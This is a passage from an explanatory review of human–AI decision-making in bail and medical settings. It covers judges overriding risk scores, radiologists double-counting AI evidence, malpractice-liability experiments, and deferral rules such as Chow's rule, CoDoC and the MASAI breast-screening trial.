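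This can make advice worse than no advice. Suppose a judge correctly believes that each of 100 defendants has a 15% risk of misconduct. She releases them all, 15 commit misconduct, and the total harm is 45 units. The court then introduces software that has no information she lacks, and it recommends detaining 40 of them. She still believes that each has a 15% risk, but she detains those 40 to protect herself. Of the 60 she releases, 9 commit misconduct, causing 27 units of harm. Of the 40 she detains, 34 would have behaved well, and detaining them adds another 34 units. The total rises from 45 to 61.

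Useless software is an extreme case, and more informative recommendations would offset some or all of this harm. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that advice can do more harm than good when the extra penalty is high and the person's own information is much better than the machine's. In the earlier Bayesian model of a doctor, advice could hurt only if the doctor combined it badly with other knowledge. This judge combines the information perfectly, but she has a personal reason to make the wrong choice.

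Judges who override risk scores face uneven pressure because of selective labels, meaning that outcomes are observed only for defendants who are released. A judge who detains someone despite a recommendation to release will probably never be blamed, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved. Doctors face a similar problem when they worry about being sued for disagreeing with an AI.

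There is some evidence that recommendations affect judges in this way. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, which fits the idea that they made leniency less risky for the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

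Judges do not always yield to this pressure. In the mid-Atlantic city, they still released more than half of the defendants whom the software recommended detaining. Where the pressure is strong, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest having the algorithm recommend detention less often, or withhold advice when its prediction is uncertain. Withholding advice also matters in breast screening.

### Should judges lose their discretion?

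Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing defendants based on the score alone, at the judges' existing release rates, would prevent about 300 misconduct offences a year in the city they studied. That is a serious argument for automation. One reply is that judges may have been pursuing aims that the score leaves out, such as avoiding the most serious crimes or treating racial groups equally.

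The researchers tested several of these possibilities. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the score. At least 74% did worse within every group the researchers examined by race, age, education and severity of charge. Judges who were more accurate than the score also tended to produce smaller racial gaps in release among defendants with the same risk, so the less accurate judges do not seem to have traded accuracy for fairness.

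These tests cannot rule out every other aim a judge might have. Holding the release rate fixed treats all detentions as equally harmful, but jailing a single mother may do much more harm than jailing someone with no dependants. A judge who releases the mother instead of a slightly safer defendant will look less accurate, even if the decision reduces total harm. The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so such a choice would have broken the rules. At sentencing, judges may lawfully pursue several aims, so a high reoffending rate among people they treat leniently would not show that their overrides were mistakes.

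The case for discretion can also be weaker when a judge's priorities conflict with those the law sets. Pressure to follow a recommendation may then improve her decisions, even though it keeps her from using some of her private information.

Full automation would prevent good overrides as well as bad ones. A court could let only its best judges override the score, but it would need many cases to identify them reliably. It could also include in the score the facts that better judges use, or give judges regular feedback about which facts predicted misconduct.

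A simpler rule would allow an override only if the judge names a relevant fact that the score did not use. This would stop judges from overriding a score just because they weigh a criminal record differently, but they could still cite a missing telephone number. The court would have to find out which facts predict misconduct, and it can learn that only from defendants whom some judge released.

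## Doctors weighing an AI reading against what they know of the patient

Most of the bail judges made poor use of the facts that their risk score left out. Doctors seem better placed to use such facts, since a radiologist reading a chest X-ray usually knows why the patient came in and what the blood tests showed, while many AI tools see only the image. A radiologist and an AI together should therefore make a better diagnosis than either could alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*.

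### One X-ray under four conditions

The experiment used the records of 324 patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. Radiologists saw each X-ray either alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The clinical history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each of several abnormalities. The radiologists knew it used only the image. They used a slider to report their own probability that each abnormality was present, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

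Clinical history matters because different illnesses can look alike. A cloudy patch on a lung could be pus, blood or other fluid. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, and without one, cancer becomes more likely.

Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients once each, 15 under each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier readings. The other 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. These repeat readings showed how the AI changed each radiologist's opinion of each patient.

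No definitive test exists for most of these abnormalities, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the answer key. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that panel. The specialists saw the clinical history but not the AI's predictions, which may make the history look somewhat more useful than it was. The main findings held with several other answer keys, though all of them relied on human readers.

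### Better information without better readings

One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random patient with the abnormality than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that optimally combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' readings scored 0.88, so the radiologists' readings added useful information.

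The radiologists did not achieve this gain themselves. When they saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18%, but their average accuracy did not significantly improve. Clinical history did help, reducing the average gap between their estimates and the panel's verdict by 4%.

The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI improved readings when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worsened them when it was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the readings of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. In the Bayesian model of a doctor receiving advice, extra information never harms someone who combines it correctly, so these radiologists must have been combining it incorrectly.

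### Too little weight and double counting

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update an estimate, which is easiest to write in odds:

updated odds = own odds × strength of the AI's evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent, given what the radiologist already knows. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weight radiologists gave each part of this calculation (technically, an exponent), where 1 is correct. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's only 0.26. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how AI advice changes people's beliefs, also found that people gave the advice too little weight.

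This error cannot explain why the AI made some readings worse, because a radiologist who makes no other mistake still adjusts their reading in the right direction, but not far enough. The second error is treating the AI's reading as independent evidence, even though the radiologist and the AI looked at the same image.

Suppose one in five patients has a certain abnormality, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as likely in patients with the abnormality as in patients without it. Her odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. The AI then reports 40%. If the AI has already taken account of everything she can see in the image, plus some details she can't, its 40% is the best available estimate and she should adopt it.

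Instead, she notices that 40% is well above the usual 20% and concludes that the AI has found further evidence of the abnormality. A probability of 40% is odds of 2 to 3, about 2.67 times the starting odds of 1 to 4. She multiplies her own odds of 1.5 by 2.67, which counts the shadow twice and gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

| How she treats the AI's 40% | Her new estimate |
|---|---|
| Correctly | 40% |
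| Allows for the overlap, but gives the AI a quarter of the proper weight | 55% |
| Treats it as independent, with full weight | 80% |
| Treats it as independent, with a quarter of the weight | 66% |

The last row is closest to what the radiologists did. Giving the AI too little weight reduces the error from double counting, but she still raises her estimate when she should lower it. In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it also gave higher estimates on average, whereas correct updating would have lowered them.

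Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make their estimates less accurate. If this radiologist gave the AI's evidence full weight but still treated it as independent, her estimate would rise from 66% to 80%, even further from the correct answer. She needs to know how much of her own evidence the AI has already used, and she can't learn that from a probability alone. If her 60% was based partly on a cough mentioned in the notes, she should end up above 40%, because the AI's reading didn't take the cough into account.

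The evidence for double counting is less direct than the evidence that average accuracy did not improve. The researchers could not observe what each radiologist noticed in an image, so they inferred it from the probabilities the radiologist reported without the AI. They also had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. But the data supported a prediction based on double counting. The researchers calculated that correct updating and double counting would push the estimate in opposite directions in about 23% of readings, and in those readings the AI reduced accuracy.

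Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. About 48% of the radiologists improved on average when using the AI, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones would. A later analysis they cite found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

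### Testing whether doctors know something a model does not

Agarwal and colleagues could measure the value of clinical history by hiding it, which a hospital cannot do with real patients. In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), Alur, Laine and colleagues devised a test that needs only past records.

Analysts first pair patients who match on every fact the model uses. They then toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the doctors' decisions for the two patients. They count how many decisions now fit what happened to the patients, and repeat the procedure many times with new coin tosses.

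Suppose two patients have the same blood results, blood pressure and symptoms, and an AI model uses only these inputs. A doctor admits the first, who needs emergency treatment, and discharges the second, who recovers at home. Swapping the two decisions would make both wrong. If doctors knew nothing useful beyond the model's inputs, random swaps between such matched patients would improve the decisions about as often as they made them worse. If the real decisions are better than almost all of the randomly swapped versions, the doctors were probably using information that the model lacked.

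Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient fainted. The score doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make severe bleeding more likely, but a doctor can ask.

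The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned to hospital within 30 days. They then compared the doctors with simple rules based on the score.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home | Correct decisions |
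|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |

The score's rules were correct more often than the doctors overall, mainly because the doctors admitted many people who could have gone home. The doctors still passed the test: among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions between the two patients would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. If the doctors had known nothing beyond those inputs, a result this lopsided would have occurred less than one time in a thousand.

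A doctor can be less accurate than a formula and still have information that the formula lacks. A hospital that compared only their accuracy might remove the doctors and lose that information. But the test does not justify letting doctors override the score whenever they like. Swapping made no difference in the other 956 pairs, so the extra information visibly affected few decisions. The test also does not identify the information, and the hospital would need to know what it is before adding it to the model.

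Admission itself may also explain part of the result. A patient in a hospital bed may receive a procedure that nobody would have performed if she had gone home, and the doctor's decision to admit her would then look like a good prediction. In these hospitals a different specialist usually decided on the procedure, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### When the AI is wrong and the evidence says so

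Information the AI lacks about a patient is of limited use if the doctor doesn't notice that the AI has become unreliable. In a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% as the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then to 50%, and finally to zero.

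In the final stage, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues, which should have warned the physicians. But only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

The 58% is better than it looks because the AI was wrong every time in that stage, so every correct answer was an override. The physicians rejected more than half of the AI's answers, yet most did not report that anything had changed. Child-abuse hotline staff in Allegheny County also resisted many of the wrong scores without getting the underlying fault fixed quickly. People can be reasonably good at spotting a bad answer but poor at keeping track of how many they have seen.

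Some of the physicians had to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's answer. Designers often recommend this to prevent automation bias, but it did not improve performance. In the final stage, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 physicians in the trial, that difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that judging first protects against a failing system.

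The trial tested a single skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The AI also failed much more abruptly than most real systems do. A slower decline might give doctors more time to notice, but each step would be harder to see.

Seeing what happens to patients should help doctors detect an AI's mistakes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments that gave physicians this feedback. In the first, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

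The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. But physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both (70 minus 20).

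The physicians' choices helped hide the error. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, only because more of them received the drug. A physician who compared recoveries between the groups would think the label was right. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other, and do the same for untreated patients. The average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which is too few for a useful comparison.

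In the second experiment the drug had no effect, but the physicians again tended to trust the labels and failed to realise that the drug did not work.

In the first experiment, the labels' effect on physicians' treatment decisions did not vary significantly with how reliable they considered the AI or how favourably they viewed AI in general. This suggests that warnings may not solve the problem. But the physicians had no medical history, symptoms or test results to set against the label, so it was reasonable for them to start by following it. In practice, doctors would have more reasons to doubt a wrong label.

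### The legal risk of disagreeing

Doctors also have a personal reason to follow an AI that detects an abnormality. If they disagree and turn out to be wrong, the AI's correct answer becomes evidence against them.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, and 50% did so when the AI had missed the bleeding too. The share rose to 72.9% when the AI had found the bleeding, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). In a second case, where the radiologist had missed a lung cancer that the AI detected, 78.7% sided with the patient.

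McLaughlin and Spiess include this kind of extra blame in their model of a judge. A radiologist who is almost sure that a flagged scan is normal may order another one to protect herself. The patient then has an unnecessary test, and the radiologist's private information goes unused. The experiments covered only doctors who missed something, so they do not show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm and harmed a patient with needless treatment.

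Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when they had data on how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, learning how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share of jurors who sided with the patient from a half to a third.

When the radiologist reads the scan can also affect how jurors judge a mistake. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study, published in March 2026, in which the same research group gave 282 mock jurors another version of the brain-bleed case. The AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleeding. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. Only 53% thought so when the radiologist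 had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

The patient's injury and the radiologist's mistake were the same in both versions. Reading the scan twice may therefore protect doctors in court even if it does not improve accuracy. The heart-sound trial suggests that hospitals should not assume a second reading makes doctors more accurate. It also takes time that a busy department may not have.

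These participants read about invented cases, while a real jury would hear from experts and argue about the verdict. Courts have set few precedents so far, but fear of a lawsuit can affect doctors' decisions even when few doctors have lost cases. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

### From experiments to hospitals

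The failure to improve on the better partner extends beyond X-rays. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner, but better than the person alone when the person was stronger.

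That meta-analysis is now mainly of historical interest because its experiments used systems that are several years old, but the reasons for the pattern may outlast those systems. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a more recent narrative review, describes doctors who reject correct suggestions that conflict with their first impression and accept wrong ones that fit it, a habit that a more accurate AI would not change.

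The size of the effects in the X-ray experiment may not carry over to newer tools. CheXpert could not read clinical notes. A tool that reads them would have some of the information that only the doctor had in the experiment, so the two would overlap more and the doctor would have less to add. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether their conclusions apply to generative AI, which might explain what it has already taken into account. However, the radiologists in the experiment performed about as well as those who originally read the same scans at Stanford, so lack of skill or effort probably does not explain the results.

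Doctors may also learn with practice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all of them.

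Over the same period, the number of scans rose by 16%, and each radiologist read nearly twice as many per month. Patient mortality did not change. The hospitals seem to have handled more work without obvious harm to patients, although mortality is a crude measure that could miss many diagnostic errors.

The drop from 30% to 12% has several possible explanations, and agreement rates can't distinguish between them. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, in which case they had been relying on it too little. They may also have become less willing to risk a lawsuit, or stopped looking as carefully.

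Neely suggests putting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. The hospital would also need to include correct AI readings and count how many of those the reviewers reject.

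## Rules for passing a case from machine to person in breast screening

Agarwal and colleagues concluded from their chest X-ray experiment that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. A hospital that follows this advice needs a rule for deciding which cases go to which. Breast screening is a good place to test such rules because it produces huge numbers of similar images and most missed cancers are eventually found.

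### What the readers can get wrong

In many screening programmes, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a conference or a third reader may settle disagreements. Each radiologist reads hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

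If a scan looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more tests. An unnecessary recall causes anxiety and can lead to invasive procedures. A missed cancer is usually worse, because the tumour may keep growing until it causes symptoms. Interval cancers, which appear after a clear result and before the next planned screening, make up about 30% of cancers in screened women and have a relatively poor prognosis, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

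Many interval cancers do not result from reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Only 37 of the mammograms (31%) showed signs that a person could see. For the other 82 women, a more careful radiologist would probably have made no difference.

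### The deferral rule and Chow's rule

Suppose each wrong decision does one unit of harm, and *c* is the cost of a radiologist's time in the same units. If the AI decides case *x*, the expected harm is the chance that the AI is wrong. If the radiologist decides, it is the chance that she is wrong, plus *c*. Passing the case to her is better when her total is lower, which gives the rule:

pass case x to the person if P(AI wrong | x) − P(person wrong | x) > c

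*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) proves that if the person's time cost nothing, the best rule would be to follow the machine or the person, whichever is more likely to be right. Researchers call methods that estimate such a rule from data "learning to defer".

An older rule comes from C. K. Chow, who was working on machines that recognise printed characters in the 1950s. It uses only the machine's confidence:

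pass case x to the person if P(AI wrong | x) > c

If *c* is 0.2, for example, the machine answers only when it is at least 80% sure. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that Chow's rule is a special case of the deferral rule, in which whoever receives the case has zero chance of error.

The two rules give different results when a case is hard for both the AI and the radiologist. Suppose a radiologist's time carries a penalty of 0.05 units. Scan A shows very dense tissue, which can hide a tumour from any reader. Scan B shows a scar from an old operation, which the AI has trouble interpreting but the radiologist recognises.

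| | AI wrong | Radiologist wrong | Chow's rule | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 20% | 18% | Pass to radiologist | Leave to AI |
| Scan B | 8% | 1% | Pass to radiologist | Pass to radiologist |

Passing scan A to the radiologist gives a total loss of 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.23 units, compared with 0.20 for leaving it to the AI, so her time is better spent elsewhere. For any given *c*, Chow's rule passes to the person every case that the deferral rule does, as well as cases where the person would do little better than the machine, or worse.

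If the radiologist has time for only one scan, a rule based on the AI's confidence would send her scan A, for a total of 0.26 expected errors (0.18 + 0.08). Sending her scan B would reduce the total to 0.21 (0.20 + 0.01).

These formulas weight all errors equally. As in the emergency department example, a screening programme should compare expected harm instead of counting errors. Suppose a missed cancer does as much harm as 50 unnecessary recalls. In 1,000 scans that the AI would clear, a radiologist would find 14 cancers but also recall 49 healthy women. Her readings would prevent net harm equal to that of 651 unnecessary recalls (14 × 50 − 49), so the scans should go to her as long as the burden of each reading is less than about two-thirds of the harm of an unnecessary recall.

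### How CoDoC learns when to defer

Nobody knows the true chance that an AI or a radiologist is wrong about a particular scan. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, estimates that chance from past cases. According to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), it needs three facts about each case: the AI's confidence score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. CoDoC does not use the images or change the existing AI it works with.

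CoDoC estimates how accurate clinicians and the AI were at each AI score, both for patients with the disease and for those without it. It then compares the two, weighting missed disease and false alarms by their relative importance. New cases go to a clinician if their scores fall where clinicians did better. These tend to be middling scores, because the AI is usually more reliable when its score is very low or very high.

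Because cancer is rare, there may be few past cancers near a given score, and many different cut-offs may fit the past data equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates, so that each past case also affects the estimates for nearby scores. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, found that smoothing made almost no difference when they had plenty of data, but improved results on new patients when they had little.

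The test of CoDoC used the records of 25,856 women screened at two centres in England between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. This follow-up makes screening decisions easier to judge than bail decisions, because a cancer that readers miss will often show up later.

| Who decides | Cancers caught | Healthy women correctly cleared | Readings per woman |
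|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two radiologists | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

When CoDoC deferred to the usual pair of radiologists, it caught about as many cancers as they did alone, with fewer false alarms and only a third of the reading. The paper's headline figure is a 25% reduction in false positives, though the rates in the table imply about 20%. When the researchers set CoDoC to catch more cancers (71.0%), it cleared fewer healthy women (95.1%). Deferring to one radiologist saved more time, but the share of cancers it caught was about 3 percentage points lower than for two radiologists.

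CoDoC also adjusted to some of the AI's weaknesses. The AI gave more false alarms than the radiologist for women over 70, and CoDoC deferred more of these women's scans even though age was not one of its inputs. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the radiologist alone still did better for that group.

Deferral can help only if the person is better than the AI in some cases that the rule can identify. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial AI tools that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It reduced false positives for three but gave no benefit for the two most accurate. To check whether a better rule could have helped, they let CoDoC learn from the test cases, which would normally invalidate the test, and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even then, there was almost nothing to gain. A hospital could run the same check before paying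 radiologists to read the cases on which its AI is least confident.

All of these results come from simulations using old records. The radiologists had given their opinions while reading every scan, and most scans were normal. In a clinic using CoDoC, they would see only the scans that were difficult for the AI, and might become quicker to recall women because they expected more cancers. They might also make more mistakes, since they would have few easy cases between the hard ones. Only a trial in a working clinic could measure these effects.

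### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a more cautious use of AI with real patients. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's latest results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. The table also includes earlier results from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's review.

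| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. The trial is strong evidence that a programme can replace many second readings with AI without missing more cancers, but weaker evidence that the AI prevents interval cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it did.

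Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, yet interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and treating those does more harm than good. The expert panel considers a benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next round of screening would help settle this, since it should find fewer cancers if the AI mainly found them early.

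MASAI did not test the deferral rule itself. The score measured how suspicious a scan looked, not how likely a radiologist was to misread it. But a second reader can correct very little on a scan that almost certainly shows no cancer, so the score was probably a reasonable guide to where a second reading would help. The trial also cannot separate the benefit of choosing which scans got a second reader from that of marking suspicious areas.

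In MASAI, a radiologist still read every scan. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version of the AI that MASAI used gave its top score, 10, to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening in Norwegian data. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the scans for the remaining 13%. If nobody had read scans scoring below 10, the programme might have missed those cancers.

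Some programmes may soon remove that radiologist. In September 2026, the company Vara announced the first European certification for autonomous AI in breast screening, according to a press release cited in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026). We cannot judge from MASAI's results how safe it would be to remove the radiologist.

### Asking for a fact instead of handing over the case

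Under deferral, either the machine or the person decides, and the other's information goes unused. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) show in *To Ask or Not to Ask* how much worse this can make decisions. In their example, the right choice among four possible answers depends on two yes-or-no facts, and the machine has one while the expert has the other.

Suppose a scan either shows a spot or does not, and a nurse knows whether the woman has felt a lump. The four combinations are equally common, and each calls for a different next step.

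| | Woman has felt a lump | Woman has not felt a lump |
|---|---|---|
| Spot on the scan | Step 1 | Step 2 |
| No spot on the scan | Step 3 | Step 4 |

If the scan shows a spot, the machine can narrow the answer to steps 1 and 2. A nurse who knows the woman has felt a lump can narrow it to steps 1 and 3. Each then has to guess, and each is right half the time. A deferral rule based only on the scan can't identify whose guess is right, so it also gets at most half of the cases right. But if the machine prompts the nurse to report whether the woman has felt a lump, it can choose the right step every time.

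Pugnana and colleagues call this approach "learning to ask". It has two models, one that uses only the machine's data and another that also uses the expert's answer. Because a model combines the facts, the expert cannot double count them the way radiologists seem to have done in the X-ray experiment.

Experts' time is limited, so the system may be allowed to ask about only a certain share of cases. For each case, it estimates:

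benefit of asking = expected loss without the answer − expected loss with the answer

The best rule is to pass cases to a person in order of expected benefit until the budget runs out, leaving out any case where the benefit is zero or less. With 1,000 scans and a budget of 10%, the system passes on the 100 scans where a person's answer should help most. If an answer would help with only 60 of them, it passes on only those 60. The system has to estimate the benefit before the person answers, so it needs past cases that show how useful such answers tend to be. The designers set this rule, and a further problem arises when an AI instead chooses for itself whether to ask its supervisor.

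The real-world benefit was much smaller than in the example. Pugnana and colleagues tested the method on about 4,400 chest X-rays with simulated experts based on real physicians' opinions. When the expert only said whether the patient was healthy, asking worked no better than deferring. When the expert gave a probability for each of four conditions, asking was up to about 5 percentage points more accurate than deferring, but with the machine consulting the expert on 90% of the scans. Asking beat both the expert alone and the machine alone only when the machine consulted the expert on at least 95% of the scans.

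Even that gain may have come partly from consulting more doctors, because the probabilities pooled the opinions of at least three physicians, while the simple verdict simulated one physician's opinion. The method probably helps most when the expert knows something that is not in the image, and this experiment did not test that case.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose both an expert and what extra information to give that expert. An expert who would be the worse choice unaided can become the better one after receiving a test result.

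### Withholding the recommendation

In a third design, a person makes every decision, but the system sometimes gives no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess's model of a judge who fears blame suggested one reason to withhold a recommendation. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) gives another, which is that a recommendation can lead people to set aside useful private information.

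In an online experiment, 1,083 people each made 25 hiring decisions about fictional applicants. They knew which job the applicant wanted but not the applicant's personality type, while the algorithm was given the type but not the job. Participants could see a chart of which combinations made a good employee, and could earn a bonus for a correct decision. All engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% in sales and 40% in communications. A perfectly rational person who knew only the job, or only the type, would be right 76% of the time.

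The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of advice.

| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best prediction for every applicant | 76.2% |
| The same predictions, withheld for two personality types | 78.8% |
| Recommendations designed for sales and communications applicants | 81.6% |
| Recommendations designed for those applicants, and withheld for two types | 80.1% |

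For the two types of applicant where the algorithm sometimes gave no recommendation, its best prediction was "hire". This was right for applicants in engineering and sales but wrong for those in communications. When there was no recommendation, a participant could use the job to tell these applicants apart.

Changing the recommendations helped even more than withholding them. Participants already knew that every engineer was good, so the most successful algorithm gave whatever advice was best for the other candidates. It therefore recommended against hiring one personality type, which was wrong for engineers of that type, but participants could often recognise and override this. The algorithm would have been less accurate on its own than the one that made the best predictions, but it led to better decisions because its advice was most useful where people were unsure.

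Combining both changes did no better than changing the recommendations alone, perhaps because people found the more complex rule harder to use. In theory, the combination should have worked best, since a perfectly rational participant would have made only one mistake in 25 decisions.

Participants had a complete chart of the right answers and knew exactly what the algorithm could see, but a radiologist would have neither advantage. She might also take a missing recommendation as a sign that a scan is difficult or that it is normal, and the design could backfire if she guesses wrong. The experiment is good evidence that the most accurate recommendation is not always the most helpful, but a screening programme would still have to find out how its own radiologists respond.

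### Too few labels and tired experts

All of these designs depend on an estimate of what the person will contribute, which can be harder to make than an estimate of the AI's accuracy. CoDoC needs cases with both a clinician's opinion and a known outcome. In one American dataset, it had thousands of scans but only 26 cancers to learn from. If radiologists had caught 20 of those 26, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 89%. Dividing the cancers by AI score would leave even fewer in each group. CoDoC still improved on both the radiologists and the AI in that dataset, but a hospital with so few cancers should be cautious about relying on the rule.

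A screening programme that updates its AI software may also need to work out the rule again, because the old rule can be wrong for the new version. In the Norwegian data, a newer version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the earlier version.

A radiologist's accuracy can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in a workshop. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. If the radiologist's chance of misreading scan B rises from 1% to 5% by noon, her advantage over the AI falls from 7 percentage points to 3. Since an advantage must exceed 5 points to justify using her time, the scan should go to her at nine o'clock but to the AI at noon.

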